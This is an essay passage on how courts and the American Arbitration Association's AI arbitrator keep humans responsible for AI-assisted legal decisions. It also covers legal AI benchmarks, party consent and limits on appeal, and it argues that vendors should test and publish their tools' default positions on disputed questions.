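Courts generally let judges use AI for support but not to make decisions. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. In England and Wales, official guidance tells judges they are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. The Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, adopted in 2018, includes "under user control" among its five principles, meaning that a judge must be able to look at the data behind a result and remain free to depart from that result. The EU's AI Act, which treats tools that help judges apply the law as high-risk, also calls for a person to make the final decision.

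All of this assumes a fairly clear line between support and decision. Summarising the evidence usually counts as support, which is permitted. But in the case of the shopkeeper who gave notice a day late, a model that reasons strictly from the rule might omit her hospital stay from the summary because it makes no difference under the lease. The judge would still make the decision herself, as the guidance requires, but without knowing a fact that might have led her to excuse the late notice.

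Judges can reduce this risk by reading the parties' own submissions, where the shopkeeper's lawyer will mention the hospital. The risk is greater for people without a lawyer, who may not know which facts to stress.

### What legal benchmarks score

Law firms can compare tools using benchmarks, the best known of which come from the testing company Vals AI. Its first legal report, in February 2025, compared four legal AI products with lawyers on tasks such as answering questions about documents, summarising them and marking up contracts. A second report, in October 2025, covered legal research. It scored answers on accuracy, the quality of the authority they cited, and whether a lawyer could readily pass them on to a client or colleague. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%.

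Those products are now more than a year old, but how they were scored matters more here than the scores. The scoring works well for a question such as how long a tenant has to sue, because a competent marker can check the answer and the citation. But if asked whether to break a contract, one tool could recommend breach and another advise against it, both with correct law and good citations, and they might get the same mark. Equal marks would be fair to the tools, but they wouldn't show that the advice was opposite, which is the difference that matters most to the client.

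A benchmark could show how the tools differ with something like a value label that lists how often each one recommends the more aggressive course in cases where good lawyers disagree.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator, which Sinnott describes as a first for a major arbitration body. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents, without witnesses. Such claims are often too small to justify the cost of ordinary arbitration, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*.

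The name is somewhat misleading. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They check that the AI has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision, called an award, with references to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

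The second step is a good safeguard, and courts could adopt it too. The shopkeeper would see that the summary had left out her hospital stay and could have it restored before anyone reasoned from the summary.

The AAA says it trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction cases. This should teach it how experienced arbitrators reason, including how strictly they enforce deadlines. Suppose a contract requires a builder to give written notice of extra work within seven days. He tells the site manager by phone the same afternoon but sends the letter on day nine. Some arbitrators would deny him payment, and others would award it because the owner knew about the work and accepted it. If most of the past awards were strict, the system's drafts will probably be strict too.

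The human arbitrator can correct for this, but how often that happens has to be measured. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that reaching a just outcome requires human judgment that nobody can easily program. A reviewer who starts from a well-written draft may still accept its view of the deadline without considering the alternative. The American Arbitration Association announced in *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the tool won a legal technology prize in March 2026. Better evidence than the prize would be how often arbitrators change the result in a draft, and how they decide the same cases without one.

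### What consent solves

Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator; otherwise, they get ordinary arbitration with a human. Their consent answers the objection that nobody gave a machine authority over people's rights, since all arbitrators get their authority from the parties. The human arbitrator's signature also matters legally. A legal scholar quoted by Bloomberg Government doubts that US courts would enforce an award made by AI alone.

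Parties can also choose a norm by consent. Two large contractors who value speed and predictability may both want strict deadlines, and an outsider has little reason to object.

But the builder with the late letter cannot choose a norm he doesn't know about. To consent to how the tool treats deadlines, he would need to know, for example, that it had drafted awards against the late party in 80 of 100 test cases. If the other side is a developer with 200 disputes a year, it will learn how the drafts tend to go and can write its contracts accordingly, while a small builder may see one dispute in ten years. The American Arbitration Association has also announced a Resolution Simulator based on the same system, according to its *AI Arbitrator*. If a small builder could use it cheaply to try his case with the letter on day six and on day nine, he would know much more about what he was agreeing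 to.

Choosing arbitration also means giving up most of the right to appeal. American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud or an arbitrator's evident bias, but usually not because the arbitrator got the law wrong or was too strict about a deadline. The same limit applies with human arbitrators, but a harsh arbitrator affects only her own cases, whereas a single AI system could draft thousands of awards.

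### Who answers for a disputed choice

In each of these settings, somebody with recognised authority already answers for the result.

| Disputed choice | Who answers for it | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor's account of a war | The teacher for the lesson, the school or its board for the tool | Complain, speak at a hearing, vote |
| Advice to break a contract | The lawyer | Refuse the advice, change lawyers, complain to the bar |
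| A strict reading of a lease | The judge | Appeal |
| A strict reading of a building contract | The arbitrator who signs the award | Very little afterwards, but refuse the tool beforehand |

The vendor is not in the table because it is usually accountable only to its customer, through their contract. For example, a parent has no vote at the company that built the AI tutor, and a tenant cannot appeal against the supplier of the judge's software.

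Citizens can replace a school board that decides badly how to teach the Civil War, which is a good reason to keep that choice away from vendors. A vendor liable for every disputed answer would have to settle the dispute for all its customers or make the tutor refuse to discuss the subject.

The present arrangement is weak because the people who answer for a tool's default positions often don't know it has them. The vendor is best placed to find these positions, because it can run the same case thousands of times. It should therefore have to test for them on questions its customers name, publish the results and give notice when an update changes them. The lawyer or board can then fairly take responsibility for using the tool. A parent would still have to take her objection to the board, but she could bring the vendor's figures.
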